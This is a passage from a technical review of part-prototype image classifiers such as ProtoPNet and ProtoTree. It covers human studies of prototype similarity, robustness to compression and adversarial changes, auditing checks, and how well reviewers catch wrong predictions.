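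Participants gave ProtoPNet prototypes an average rating of 2.9 for the species they believed correct and 2.0 or 2.1 for species they believed incorrect. For ProtoTree, the averages were 2.4 and 2.0. Even the highest average, 2.9, is just below "somewhat similar". People evidently took the ratings seriously and used visible resemblance to decide which species was correct, which is how the explanation is meant to be used.

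### A larger test with seven methods

In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) set out to measure the same things as HIVE with a better design. They objected that HIVE covered only two part-prototype methods and one data set, and that people interpret the steps of a rating scale differently. They also criticized its rectangles, which often cover much more than the region the heatmap highlights. Finally, they objected that HIVE hid the scores and sorted the prototypes by class, which departs from how the models reach a decision.

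The first three objections apply to HIVE's similarity ratings. The complaint about hidden scores is reasonable for a test of whether people can follow a decision, but a study of perceived similarity has good reason to hide the scores, because a participant who sees that the network scored a match at 95% will be inclined to agree.

Davoodi and colleagues trained seven methods on CUB-200, on photographs of 196 car models, and on seven classes of animals from the cat and dog families, including foxes and wolves. Five were ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, TesNet, ProtoPool and Deformable ProtoPNet, the last of which uses prototypes made of pieces that can shift position. The sixth, SPARROW, adds training terms meant to make each prototype narrow and distinct. The seventh, ACE, was a baseline with no prototype training. It cuts images into segments, passes the segments through an ordinary classifier and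 groups those whose vectors lie close together.

All the networks were ResNet-18s, and the classifiers had to reach 70% accuracy, or 90% on the cats and dogs. ProtoPool reached only 49.5% on cars but was kept in the study. Workers on Mechanical Turk had to answer all seven questions of a qualification test correctly. Each batch of ten questions included two with known answers, to catch people who were guessing. The study used an outline around the area where the heatmap exceeded 70% instead of the rectangle.

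In the first experiment, workers saw two prototypes from different methods and chose the better one. They were asked to imagine someone pointing at the marked region and saying that the picture shows a bird, or a car, because of this part. A second version added the answers "both" and "none", which gave an estimate of how many prototypes people find acceptable. The second experiment had the same two versions, but each item paired a prototype with its matched region in a new photograph, and workers judged whether the two regions showed the same thing. The prototype was the one that mattered most to the classification of that photograph. A third experiment asked people to predict the model's output from its explanation. The table gives the results of the third experiment and of the versions with "both" and "none".

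| Method | Prototype acceptable | Prototype and matched region similar | Output predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | not tested |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

The second column of figures is the important one for the two-way condition. For every method, people rejected more than half of the matches, even though these were the matches that counted most. A clear prototype does not guarantee a clear match. Workers accepted nine out of ten ProtoTree prototypes, but only about one in three of the matches ProtoTree made with them. An auditor who looks only at the stored prototypes would miss this problem.

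The format may have lowered these percentages somewhat, because workers were still asked to pick the closer pair and might have chosen just one even if they found both fairly similar. But this cannot explain most of the gap. When ProtoPNet's matches appeared beside SPARROW's, workers selected ProtoPNet's 35% of the time and SPARROW's 31%, so they must have answered "none" in at least a third of those comparisons. The 95% for TesNet's prototypes also came from the same format.

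Later designs did little to improve on ProtoPNet. TesNet's lead of under three points could easily be chance, since each method appeared in roughly 570 of the 1,984 comparisons. Workers split almost evenly when choosing between the two directly. They accepted 31% of ACE's pairs, which came from an ordinary classifier's latent space, and networks built for "this looks like that" scored only 1 to 12 points higher. ACE had a harder task, however, because its pairs were members of the same group and not necessarily each other's closest match.

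The outlines in the experiment follow the standard heatmap, which often marks the wrong pixels, as the deletion tests showed. Two outlined regions may therefore look different because the outlines are misplaced, even if the regions that drive the score look alike. Davoodi and colleagues also report no figure for pairs that people had matched by hand, so there is no ceiling to compare with 43%. Still, the gap appeared again in their study, which replaced the rating scale and the rectangles and added four more part-prototype networks and two more data sets.

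### How accurate networks can match unlike patches

A classifier can be correct without close matches, as long as the image matches the right class better than the others. For example, in a network with one prototype per class, a photograph's best squared distance might be 1 for the right class and 2 for the rest. ProtoPNet's formula then gives scores of about 0.69 and 0.41. The network picks the right class, although that class's prototype may look nothing like the matched region.

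Davoodi and colleagues found a case like this while preparing their experiments. TesNet classified about 88% of the cats and dogs correctly with only seven prototypes, one per class, but the prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched. Using fewer prototypes shortens an explanation but can make each comparison in it less believable. Davoodi and colleagues advise looking at the whole set of top prototypes for a decision, because the matches below the first may be more or less convincing than it is.

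*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022) shows that the problem persists in images much simpler than photographs. It used rendered scenes of simple solids such as cubes, spheres and cones, with three shapes defining each class. A person would expect one prototype per shape. ProtoPNet had high test accuracy, but all its prototypes for one class showed background, and some prototypes for other classes straddled two shapes.

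They then made the task easier by giving each class two shapes that appeared in no other class. Both of ProtoPNet's prototypes for a class tended to show the same shape, since one shape was enough to tell the classes apart and training did not reward learning the other. A ProtoTree prototype showing the edges of a cube matched a sphere. These are individual examples, and the paper does not report how often they occur, but clutter and fine detail can hardly explain the mismatch in such simple images.

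### What the class numbers gave away

In the third experiment, participants were right 96% of the time when asked to name the class number that ProtoPNet had chosen, but the screen showed them the class number of each prototype. They also saw the photograph, the ten prototypes with the highest scores, and the confidence of each match as a percentage of the top one.

In ProtoPNet, every prototype belongs to one class. If seven of the ten prototypes are labelled 90, two 12 and one 45, a participant can answer "90" without looking at the pictures. Davoodi and colleagues encouraged this in their instructions, which told participants to look at the class numbers and explained that the model chooses by "how similar and frequent the prototypes are".

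The selection of photographs also helped, because Davoodi and colleagues used only cases in which the model reached the same decision from its top ten prototypes as from all of them. This was sensible, since people cannot be expected to predict a decision from evidence that did not produce it, but it excluded the cases where ten prototypes are misleading. On CUB-200, ProtoPool reached the same decision from ten prototypes in only 12% of cases, and from 100 of its 202 prototypes in only 39%.

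The ProtoPool results partly test how much the class numbers mattered. ProtoPool's classes share prototypes, so participants saw three class numbers beside each one and could no longer simply count. Accuracy fell to 49%. Participants also did far worse than 96% in HIVE's choice task, where every candidate species had its own set of prototypes and counting was useless. Both comparisons are imperfect because the models and tasks also differ in other ways. Showing the same ten rows with the pictures blanked out would have settled the question, but Davoodi and colleagues report no such condition.

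The class numbers could account for most or all of the 96%. That figure shows that laypeople can combine ten labelled pieces of evidence into a verdict, which is the step from score to decision. The 40% figure is a better measure of whether they understood any of the matches, which the 96% does not test.

### Recognisable prototypes

In a small study by Sinhamahapatra and colleagues, fifteen participants had to identify ten everyday classes, such as snowmobiles, from prototype images alone. They were right 98% of the time with prototypes from ProtoPNet and 55% of the time with those from ProtoTree, whose early branching points use prototypes from unrelated classes. But when asked about single prototypes, participants found only 27% of ProtoPNet's and 20% of ProtoTree's "totally useful" for identifying the class.

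The 98% and 27% figures are compatible. Some of the snowmobile prototypes show the entire vehicle, and one such picture is enough to identify the class, whatever the other nine show. Guessing was also much easier with ten familiar classes than it would be with 200 species of birds. And recognising a picture doesn't let the viewer predict what the network will match with it. In the examples Sinhamahapatra and colleagues print, a prototype showing a snowmobile's skis matched wheels, tracks and whole vehicles in new photographs.

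A later study shows that a prototype can mislead even when it looks right and matches the right images. In *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025) studied the task of telling handwritten zeros from all other digits. Their prototypes stand for whole images, and a decoder turns them into pictures, as in the 2017 network that preceded ProtoPNet. They copied four prototypes from a deeper network into a simple one, froze them, and trained the rest of the simple network, which then classified 99.83% of the digits correctly.

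One of the network's four prototypes decoded to a clear zero. The twelve test images closest to it were all zeros, and the network classified them all correctly, so the network's measure of similarity to this prototype would match a person's. But when García-Cuesta and colleagues converted the weights of the last layer into percentages, the prototype counted 66% towards "others" and only 34% towards "zero". A user who saw only the picture would have concluded that the prototype counted mainly towards "zero".

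A split of 66 to 34 is weak support, and the other prototypes evidently outweighed it. The result also comes from one very simple task and was not tested on users. ProtoPNet is less prone to the problem because each prototype starts training with a positive weight for its own class. Even so, an auditor should put the last-layer weights next to the pictures, since similarity to a prototype can count for or against a class.

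García-Cuesta and colleagues also found that prototypes can decode to clear pictures without being trained. They gave a network random prototype vectors, froze them and trained the rest of the network on all ten digits. Accuracy was comparable and the decoded prototypes were sharp, because the encoder and decoder had adapted to the random vectors. A sharp decoded picture is therefore poor evidence that the prototype itself has learned anything. Projection avoids this weakness by tying the picture to a real training patch.

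### Measuring the gap in a particular model

The published percentages come from laypeople judging bird, car and animal photographs, so anyone responsible for a different model has to measure the gap between model and human similarity again. Hoffmann and colleagues expect this gap to do more harm in medical imaging than with birds, because people immediately notice an absurd match between two birds but have no such instinct for tissue.

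The simplest reliable method is to show participants a reference patch and two others, and ask which of the two looks more like the reference. Participants don't need a rating scale, and the auditor can check how often the network's distances give the same order. Guessing would produce 50% agreement. The auditor should also record how often two people agree with each other, since the network is unlikely to match people's answers more often than that. If people agree with one another 80% of the time and with the network 60% of the time, the network's shortfall is 20 points, measured against 80% rather than 100%.

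HIVE and Davoodi and colleagues both collected human judgements on matches that the network had already picked. This tests whether patches the network scores as similar look alike to people, but not whether patches that look alike to people get high scores from the network. To test that, the auditor has to ask people to pick patches that look alike, then look up the network's scores for those pairs. The participants should have the same training as the eventual reviewers, because a radiologist and a layperson see different things in an X-ray. It also makes sense to test the highlighted regions first, so that a badly placed outline isn't mistaken for a difference between the network's similarity scores and human judgement.

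### Describing and illustrating prototypes better

The easiest repairs give the viewer more information about the network without changing it. *This Looks Like That, Because ...*, from 2020, adds a description of how much colour hue, saturation, contrast, shape and texture matter to a prototype. The method alters one characteristic of an image at a time and measures how far the similarity score falls. Suppose a yellow wing scores 4.6, and the score drops to 1.9 when the hue changes but only to 4.4 when the texture does. The description would then list hue as the most important characteristic, and a viewer who had attributed the score to the feather pattern could correct the mistake.

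Such descriptions address the part of Hoffmann and colleagues' argument that concerns shared reasons. They do not change any match, so a head and a stomach will still appear side by side, now with a note that they share a colour. The list of characteristics is fixed in advance, so if the network relies on something outside it, such as faint compression marks, the description will attribute the effect to whichever listed characteristic overlaps with it. Neither of the large rating studies tested whether these descriptions help people predict what a network will match.

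Another option is to show several patches for each prototype. A single patch of a bird's neck might represent its colour, its curve or its edge against the sky, but three patches that share only the curve suggest that the prototype represents the curve. Several patches can also reveal that a prototype has no clear meaning. In Sinhamahapatra and colleagues' examples, a rusty blackbird prototype appears to show the neck, but its closest matches in test photographs centre on the eyes, the beak or the neck. The viewer can see that "neck" is the wrong label but still doesn't know what the prototype represents.

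More exact highlighting has a similar limit. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues redrew some ProtoPNet explanations with relevance propagation, which traces a score back to the pixels. For the red-breasted merganser, a duck, the new map highlighted the beak, while the prototype's rectangle showed the back of the head. They judged the maps more precise but not reliably easier to interpret. All these additions take time to read, which an auditor is more likely to have than a reviewer with ten prototypes on the screen.

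### Training on human similarity judgements

Developers have to change the latent space to close the gap between the model's similarity and human similarity. PIP-Net does a little of this by training the network to treat two altered versions of a patch as the same. This helps the network match patches that look alike to people, but it doesn't stop the network from matching patches that look different.

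Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, used human judgements of similarity. Crowd workers saw a reference image and two candidates and chose the candidate that looked more similar to the reference. They made 4,000 such judgements on 200 photographs of butterflies and moths, and 2,000 on chest X-rays with and without pneumonia. The study used nearest-neighbour explanations of whole images, so its results do not apply directly to part-prototypes.

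Training then combined two penalties with equal weight. One is the usual penalty for wrong class labels. The other applies to each human judgement, where d is the distance in latent space:

penalty = max(d(reference, chosen) − d(reference, rejected) + 1, 0)

If the chosen image is at a distance of 2.0 and the rejected one at 2.5, the penalty is 0.5. The penalty is zero once the rejected image is at least one unit farther away than the chosen one. The network therefore has to arrange the images so that the classes separate and the distances follow human perception.

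Liu and colleagues tested whether this worked by showing people a test image with two neighbours from the same class, one retrieved by the new network and one by an ordinary classifier, and asking which looked closer. By this measure, the training hardly narrowed the gap. People preferred the new network's choice 53.2% of the time for butterflies and moths, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and 51.6% of the time for X-rays, which was not statistically significant.

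The effect on people's decisions was much larger. Participants saw the nearest example from each class, without the model's prediction, and classified the image themselves.

| Examples shown | Butterfly or moth | Pneumonia or normal |
|---|---|---|
| Random, one per class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest, ordinary classifier | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Nearest, trained on human judgements | 95.3% | 79.1% |

The ordinary classifier's neighbours were worse than random examples for butterflies and moths, so a mismatch in similarity can mislead people. The improvement from 60.5% to 95.3% is hard to reconcile with a preference of 53.2%. The discrepancy probably arose because the preference test compared only neighbours from the same class, whereas a decision depends on the contrast between the classes. In simulations with artificial insects, the team also compared neighbours from the opposite class, and the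 new network's advantage was usually larger for those neighbours.

In the simulations, similarity judgements derived mechanically from the class labels, with images of the same class always counted as more similar, led the simulated person to worse decisions than an ordinary classifier did. Judgements between two candidates of the same class, which contain no information about the labels, worked as well as the full set, so the benefit came from human perception.

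People's similarity judgements can also conflict with the labels, because people sometimes find an image from the wrong class more similar. In the simulations, discarding these judgements improved decisions but slightly reduced the perceived similarity of the neighbours. If classes differ in ways that people do not see, a network cannot both fully satisfy the two-way condition and classify well. The choice of judges therefore matters. Liu and colleagues collected their X-ray judgements from laypeople, and a hospital that did the same might train its network to give less weight to signs that only a radiologist notices. Liu and colleagues also warn that judgements based on X-rays of one sex or racial group may not generalise to other patients.

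Closer agreement with human perception also makes a model more persuasive. In an extreme case, one network would make the prediction and another, trained only on human similarity judgments, would find a similar-looking example with the predicted label. Liu and colleagues call this persuasion rather than justification, because the example has no connection to the reasons for the prediction. Their method avoids this by using a single latent space both to predict and to choose examples.

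However, a single latent space does not remove the danger. In a further condition, Liu and colleagues showed the nearest example from the predicted class and the most distant example from the other class. With the network trained on human judgements, accuracy on the X-rays rose from 79.1% to 90.0%. They used this display only to evaluate the network and advise against using it in practice because it encourages people to follow the prediction and probably leads to over-reliance.

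In one simulation, the simulated person judged similarity only by the insects' tail length and texture, which had nothing to do with their class. When the display showed the nearest example from each class, training on that person's judgements barely improved accuracy, which was 75.9% compared with 75.3% for the ordinary classifier. With the persuasive display, accuracy was 100%, because the network's predictions were all correct and the simulated person followed every one. If the network had made mistakes, this person could not have noticed them.

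## Checking that the explanation survives noise, compression and manipulation

Compressing a photograph can change a ProtoPNet's explanation of it, even if people see no difference. Hoffmann and colleagues demonstrated this with JPEG, a common image format that saves space by discarding fine detail, leaving faint marks that people barely notice. They randomly picked 100 of the 200 species in CUB-200, compressed the training photographs of those species to 20% quality, and left the rest alone. A data set could end up with this mix by accident, for instance if its images came from two archives with different storage settings.

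### Half of the species compressed

Hoffmann and colleagues trained three ProtoPNets on the mixed photographs, then tested them on photographs of the species whose training images had been compressed, both with and without compression. In the published examples, the compressed version strongly matched a prototype in a place where a person would also see the resemblance, but the same prototype's score fell sharply on the original version. This drop violates the half of the two-way condition that requires high scores for patches that look alike to people.

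The scores also did not all shrink by the same proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues plotted the 75 highest-scoring prototypes for three photographs, and the prototypes at the top generally differed between the two versions of each photograph. A reviewer would therefore have seen different evidence depending on how the file was saved. The examples show cases where the experiment succeeded, and the paper does not report the average fall in the score, but the accuracy figures in its appendix cover the whole test set.

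| Network | Ordinary training, original test photographs | Mixed training, test photographs compressed in the same way | Mixed training, original test photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.6% | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The last two columns use identical photographs for the 100 species that were not compressed, so the whole drop comes from the other 100 species. Accuracy on those must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points.

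The middle column is higher than the first, probably because the network used the compression marks to rule out half of the species list. Developers who drew their test and training photographs from the same archives would see this fault as a gain in accuracy.

The explanation did not reveal the problem. Compression artifacts cover the whole photograph, so even a heatmap that highlighted exactly the right pixels would not have shown whether the network was responding to the bird or to the file format.

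Hoffmann and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by compressing each training photograph with a probability of 50%, whatever its species. The accuracy gap between compressed and original test photographs shrank to less than two percentage points, and accuracy on the originals was between 76.3% and 77.7%, close to that of ordinary ProtoPNets. The scores of the top prototypes became much less erratic, although some of the problem remained. This remedy takes little effort, but developers can only apply it to a difference they have thought of.

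### Images from other cameras and scanners

JPEG was a convenient choice for the experiment. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that other kinds of noise, such as speckle in ultrasound images, have the same effect. They also warn about differences in lighting, device, zoom and motion, but they tested none of these. Compression is a realistic concern in hospitals, since *Subtle Data Crimes* (2021) reports that saving scans in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, sometimes involves JPEG compression.

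More direct evidence comes from pathology, where scanners turn tissue slides into digital images. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten large networks that developers use as a starting point for diagnostic models. In nine of them, how close an image was to its 200 nearest neighbours in latent space depended more on which medical centre the images came from than on the type of cancer. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists staining, scanner hardware, surgical technique and laboratory protocol as sources of differences between centres.

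These networks had no prototypes, so applying the findings to explanations is an inference. A nearest-neighbour explanation built on such a latent space would tend to retrieve slides from the same hospital, and a pathologist might mistake a similar tint for evidence of the same disease. The danger is greatest when the source of an image predicts its label. If a specialist cancer centre supplied most of the malignant slides, its scanner could become a misleading cue, as compression did for the birds. The model might then lose both its accuracy and its usual matches when the centre bought a new scanner.

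### Deliberate changes to images and prototypes

In their other experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that changes to a photograph too small for people to see could move a prototype's best match from a bird's head to its stomach, while the network still predicted the correct species. Checking only for changed predictions would miss this.

In a sample of 200 correctly classified photographs, Hoffmann and colleagues used a deliberate attack to move the match of at least one of the five top prototypes in 99.5% of cases with ResNet-18 and 93% with ResNet-34. These rates count a move to any other position, so some of the new matches may have been less absurd than matching a head to a stomach. The rates also don't measure the effect of ordinary noise.

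The prototypes themselves can also be tampered with. Baniecki and Biecek (2025) showed in *Birds look like cars* that they can be altered so that the explanation misleads while accuracy stays high. High test accuracy is therefore no evidence that the stored examples are genuine.

### How much robust training helps

Hoffmann and colleagues describe their paper as a call for caution. They do not dispute that prototypes are useful in general, and they write that ProtoPNets usually give explanations people can understand. One of them, Claudio Fanconi, later built a prototype network for text with Vandenhirtz and other colleagues, described in *This Reads Like That* (2023). In the limitations section, they acknowledge that the network still relies on a black-box encoder, which turns sentences into vectors, and that manipulated inputs can lead to explanations that make no sense to people.

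The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers train a network on inputs altered to mislead it. In Hoffmann and colleagues' tests, it cut the rate of movable matches by about two thirds but also greatly reduced accuracy.

| Network | Movable matches, ordinary training | Movable matches, adversarial training | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
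| ResNet-18 | 99.5% | 34% | 75.8% | 56.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 93% | 27% | 79.6% | 58.8% |

Few hospitals would accept a 20-point drop in accuracy to get an explanation that an attacker could still move in about 30% of cases.

A more recent study suggests that adversarial training does not always reduce performance on unaltered inputs. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, applied a newer form of it to a prototype network that identifies birds from recordings. Under one strong attack on the prototypes, a robustness score between 0 and 1 rose from 0.27 to 0.65. The score combines how well the predictions withstand the attack with how little the latent vectors move towards the attacker's target. Average precision on unaltered recordings also rose, from 0.38 to 0.42.

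The test data may explain the difference. The CUB-200 test photographs resemble the training photographs, but Heinrich and colleagues trained on clear recordings of single birds and tested on continuous field recordings from various devices, with wind, traffic and overlapping calls. A network that ignores small changes has an advantage on such recordings. The gains tended to be larger where the test recordings differed more from the training recordings, but with only seven test sets this is weak support. Heinrich and colleagues caution that the benefit may not carry over to other kinds of audio. Stronger attacks on the predictions still defeated every version of the network.

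Prototypes may also make the predictions themselves more robust. *Robust Text Classification* (Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023) tested whether attacks such as swapping synonyms or misspelling words could turn a correct classification into a wrong one. Adding prototypes to a language model lowered the attacks' success rate in all 45 combinations of model, data set and attack. For BERT, a widely used language model, the most effective attack on news articles succeeded 70.5% of the time with prototypes and 88.8% without. Training on altered texts helped more than prototypes did, and networks with few prototypes were less robust, which is a drawback when short explanations are needed.

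Sourati and colleagues provide good evidence about predictions, but they did not test whether the prototypes behind a classification stayed the same when the wording changed. Their results therefore do not address the problem raised by Hoffmann and colleagues, whose head-to-stomach photographs kept their correct labels.

Some prototype classifiers have a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an image won't alter their prediction. Suppose a classifier stores whole images as prototypes, compares them with a new image pixel by pixel, and chooses the class of the nearest one. If the nearest prototype of the right class is at a distance of 4 and the nearest of any other class is at 10, no change to the image smaller than 3 can alter the prediction. Such a change moves each distance by less than 3, so the first stays below 7 and the second stays above it.

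Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, explain that a deep network loses this guarantee because a tiny change to the image can move its vector a long way in latent space. They prove that a weaker guarantee holds if the network stretches distances near the image by at most a factor L. A safe radius of ε in latent space then becomes a safe radius of ε/L in the image. For example, if ε is 3 and L is 6, the prediction is safe against image changes smaller than 0.5.

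Khan and colleagues trained networks to limit how much they stretch distances between inputs. On handwritten digits, their prototype classifier kept 52.9% accuracy under an attack that left the unconstrained models almost useless. Training enforces the limit only at sampled points around the training images, so the measured improvement does not guarantee robustness. A limit that held everywhere would also restrict how far an attacker could push a ProtoPNet's similarity scores, since these depend only on distance. That would protect the explanation as well as the prediction, but this is an inference from the similarity formula that the experiments did not test.

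### Checking where the prototypes come from

Robust training leaves gaps, so an auditor needs to inspect the finished model. The checks in this part are inferences from how projection works, and none of the studies above tested them.

The auditor should look at the whole source image of every prototype. A small patch of dark texture could come from a wing, a branch or something that doesn't belong in the data set, and the full image usually shows which. At ten seconds per image, checking 2,000 prototypes takes about five and a half hours.

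Next, the auditor confirms that each source image belongs to the trusted training data and has the right class label. Developers can make this easy by recording a digital fingerprint of every training file when they assemble the data, and by storing the file name and patch position with each prototype. The auditor can then run the source image through the network again. In a ProtoPNet, the distance between a projected prototype and its source patch should be zero, apart from rounding. A larger distance means someone has changed the prototype or the network since projection, or the records are wrong. This comparison is impossible in PIP-Net, which has no separately stored prototype vectors.

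Genuine images can still produce a misleading prototype. In the compression experiment, every prototype came from a real training photograph of the right species and would have passed all these checks. The auditor should also count how many images of each class came from each camera, scanner or archive. If nearly all the images of one class share a source, the network may have learned to recognise the source.

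### Recomputing the scores after harmless changes

The remaining check is to alter the image in ways that should not matter and see whether the explanation changes. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) published a version of this test, with software to run it, in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*. They raise brightness, contrast and saturation by 12.5%, shift the hue slightly, and add mild noise, blur and JPEG compression at 90% quality, all at once. For each of the five highest-scoring prototypes, they measure how much its score changes, how far its best match moves, and how much its rank among all the prototypes changes.

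PIP-Net had the steadiest scores and locations of the models compared, as expected given that it was trained on altered versions of the same patch. *OPAL* (2026) also found PIP-Net the most stable under random noise on CUB-200, although its prototypes still changed rank, probably because the top scores were so close that small differences reordered them. A change of rank alone is therefore not a reason to reject a model, but a large fall in the score of a decisive prototype is.

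Auditors should examine prototypes one by one, because an average can hide the fragile ones. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) reported a similar problem in a related family of models, which decide from scores for a list of concepts. In one model whose concepts were image crops, corrupting the images typically shifted a concept's score by about 0.05, but the most fragile scores moved by up to 0.12. The fragile concepts were small, thin, blurry crops, and mostly the same ones were fragile under every type of corruption. If prototypes behave similarly, auditors may need to test only a few types of corruption to find the fragile ones.

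The changes should match those the model will encounter in use. The published test compresses images to 90% quality, which is far milder than the 20% in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, so a model could pass it and still depend on the marks left by stronger compression. It also makes sense to apply each change separately, since a combined test cannot show which one caused a fall. For a change of scanner, the most informative test is to image the same object on both devices. Pathologists can scan a slide twice, but repeating a patient's X-ray would expose them to needless radiation, so the auditor would have to simulate the difference.

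Tests with harmless changes, such as noise and compression, reveal accidental weaknesses, but a model that passes them may still be open to deliberate manipulation. If someone has a motive to deceive the reviewer, the hospital or company also has to control who can edit the images and model files.

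## Testing whether reviewers catch wrong predictions

A reviewer can approve a wrong prediction even when its explanation highlights the right pixels, matches parts as a person would and stays the same under noise. To measure how often this happens, researchers have to ask people to judge real predictions, some of them wrong. Kim and colleagues did this for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree in HIVE, the framework they also used to collect similarity ratings for both models.

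### How HIVE worked

HIVE comprised 19 studies with 50 participants each, 950 people in all, and each study paired one explanation method with one task. Besides the two prototype models, Kim and colleagues tested two methods that explain by heatmap. Grad-CAM colours the regions of a photograph that contributed most to an ordinary classifier's prediction. BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions of the photograph and displays that evidence as a heatmap. Kim and colleagues tested all four methods on bird photographs from CUB-200, where the classifiers' accuracies ranged from 74.2% for BagNet to 81.7% for ProtoTree. They also tested the heatmap methods on ImageNet.

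The participants lived in the United States, and most knew little about machine learning. Kim and colleagues chose bird identification because it is hard for non-experts, and they hid the species names so that nobody could answer from memory. Before starting, each participant read a plain description of the method and saw explanations of one correct and one wrong prediction.

HIVE's participants saw simpler explanations than a real system would display. Besides hiding the similarity scores, Kim and colleagues removed ProtoPNet's heatmaps and weights, as the supplementary material describes, leaving only the prototypes beside the regions they matched. Davoodi and colleagues' objection to hiding the scores is stronger here than it was for the similarity ratings. If good matches usually score around 5 and the best match for a prediction scores only 1.2, a reviewer has a reason to doubt the prediction,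 but HIVE's participants couldn't see the scores. Seeing high scores, however, might have made them more trusting. Davoodi and colleagues also point out that HIVE treats every piece of an explanation as meaningful by itself, which is not always the case.

### Accepting or rejecting one prediction

In the first task, participants saw ten photographs one at a time, each with a single prediction and its explanation. Five of the predictions were correct and five were wrong, in random order. Participants rated their confidence from 1 (confident that the prediction is wrong) to 4 (confident that it is correct), and a rating of 3 or 4 counted as accepting the prediction. The task is close to a reviewer's actual job, except that real models make fewer mistakes. The table gives the results for birds.

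| Method | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |

Good explanations would lead people to accept nearly all correct predictions and hardly any wrong ones. With every method, participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. The rate was lowest with ProtoPNet, at 53.6%, which is not statistically distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance.

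Participants who saw ProtoPNet's explanations rated their confidence at 3.0 on average for correct predictions and 2.4 for wrong ones, the largest difference of the four methods. A hospital that asked reviewers to rate their confidence, instead of answering yes or no, could send the doubtful cases to a second reader.

ProtoTree's explanations were close to useless for this task. Kim and colleagues could not conclude that participants did better than guessing, so they ran another version in which people picked the first step of the tree's reasoning that they disagreed with. Overall accuracy was 52.8%, again no better than chance. Participants could follow a simple decision tree, correctly answering 86.5% of the questions about one that classified fruit. They more likely struggled with the prototype matches, since ProtoTree's scores had almost no correlation with human similarity ratings.

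ProtoPNet's lead over the heatmaps may have little to do with its matched parts. It shows each prototype with the picture it came from, so its explanations include whole photographs of the predicted species, while a heatmap is drawn only on the new photograph. To make the comparison fairer, Kim and colleagues repeated the heatmap studies with three example photographs of the predicted species added.

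| Method | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| Grad-CAM with three photographs | 83.2% | 63.2% | 20.0 points |
| BagNet with three photographs | 83.6% | 55.6% | 28.0 points |

With the photographs, Grad-CAM rose to the level of ProtoPNet and BagNet rose above it. The studies used different models and participants, so small differences mean little, but the results show no sign that matched parts help people more than a few ordinary pictures of the species do. Participants also took longer with matched parts, averaging 13.6 minutes for a ProtoPNet study and just under 7 for a heatmap study.

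Participants varied widely in how often they rejected wrong predictions explained by ProtoPNet, with a standard deviation of 35.9 percentage points. If everyone had been equally likely to reject a wrong prediction, the standard deviation would have been only about 22 points, given that each person judged five such photographs. Some of the extra variation probably comes from the photographs, because each group of five participants saw a different set of ten. The rest suggests that some people are much better than others at this kind of review, and that an average from one group may not hold for another.

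A later experiment found even less benefit from ProtoPNet. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) compares ProtoPNet with ProtoConcepts, a variant that illustrates each prototype with several image patches instead of one. Users averaged 51.5% accuracy with ProtoPNet's explanations, which was not significantly better than guessing (p = 0.288). Accuracy with ProtoConcepts' explanations averaged 62.1%, significantly higher than with ProtoPNet's.

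### Choosing among four predictions

Kim and colleagues regarded a second task as their main test. Participants saw a photograph with four predictions, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. A tendency to agree with whatever the screen shows doesn't help here, because participants can't agree with all four predictions. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy.

On photographs that the model had classified correctly, participants picked the right species 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. With heatmaps, they were right 71.2% of the time using Grad-CAM and 45.6% using BagNet.

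ProtoTree's version of the task differed because a full path of up to ten steps had overwhelmed people in a pilot study. Participants saw the model's decisions up to the last two steps, then judged whether each of the two remaining prototypes was present in the photograph. Their two answers led to one of four species. If the two judgements were equally hard and independent, an overall accuracy of 33.8% means that people got each one right about 58% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

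For the prototype models, Kim and colleagues used only photographs that the model had classified correctly, because they considered ProtoPNet's explanations complex. They still cut the number of photographs per person from ten to four. The 54.5% therefore does not show whether people would notice a mistake.

The heatmap studies included wrong predictions, for which the four options were the three species the model ranked highest and the correct one. With Grad-CAM, participants' accuracy fell from 71.2% when the model was right to 26.4% when it was wrong, which is about chance. With BagNet, it fell from 45.6% to 32.0%. People using Grad-CAM had apparently learned to spot the species the model ranked highest, which is also the right answer whenever the model is right. When Kim and colleagues asked them directly which species the model had chosen, they were correct for 69.2% of the photographs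 that the model had classified correctly.

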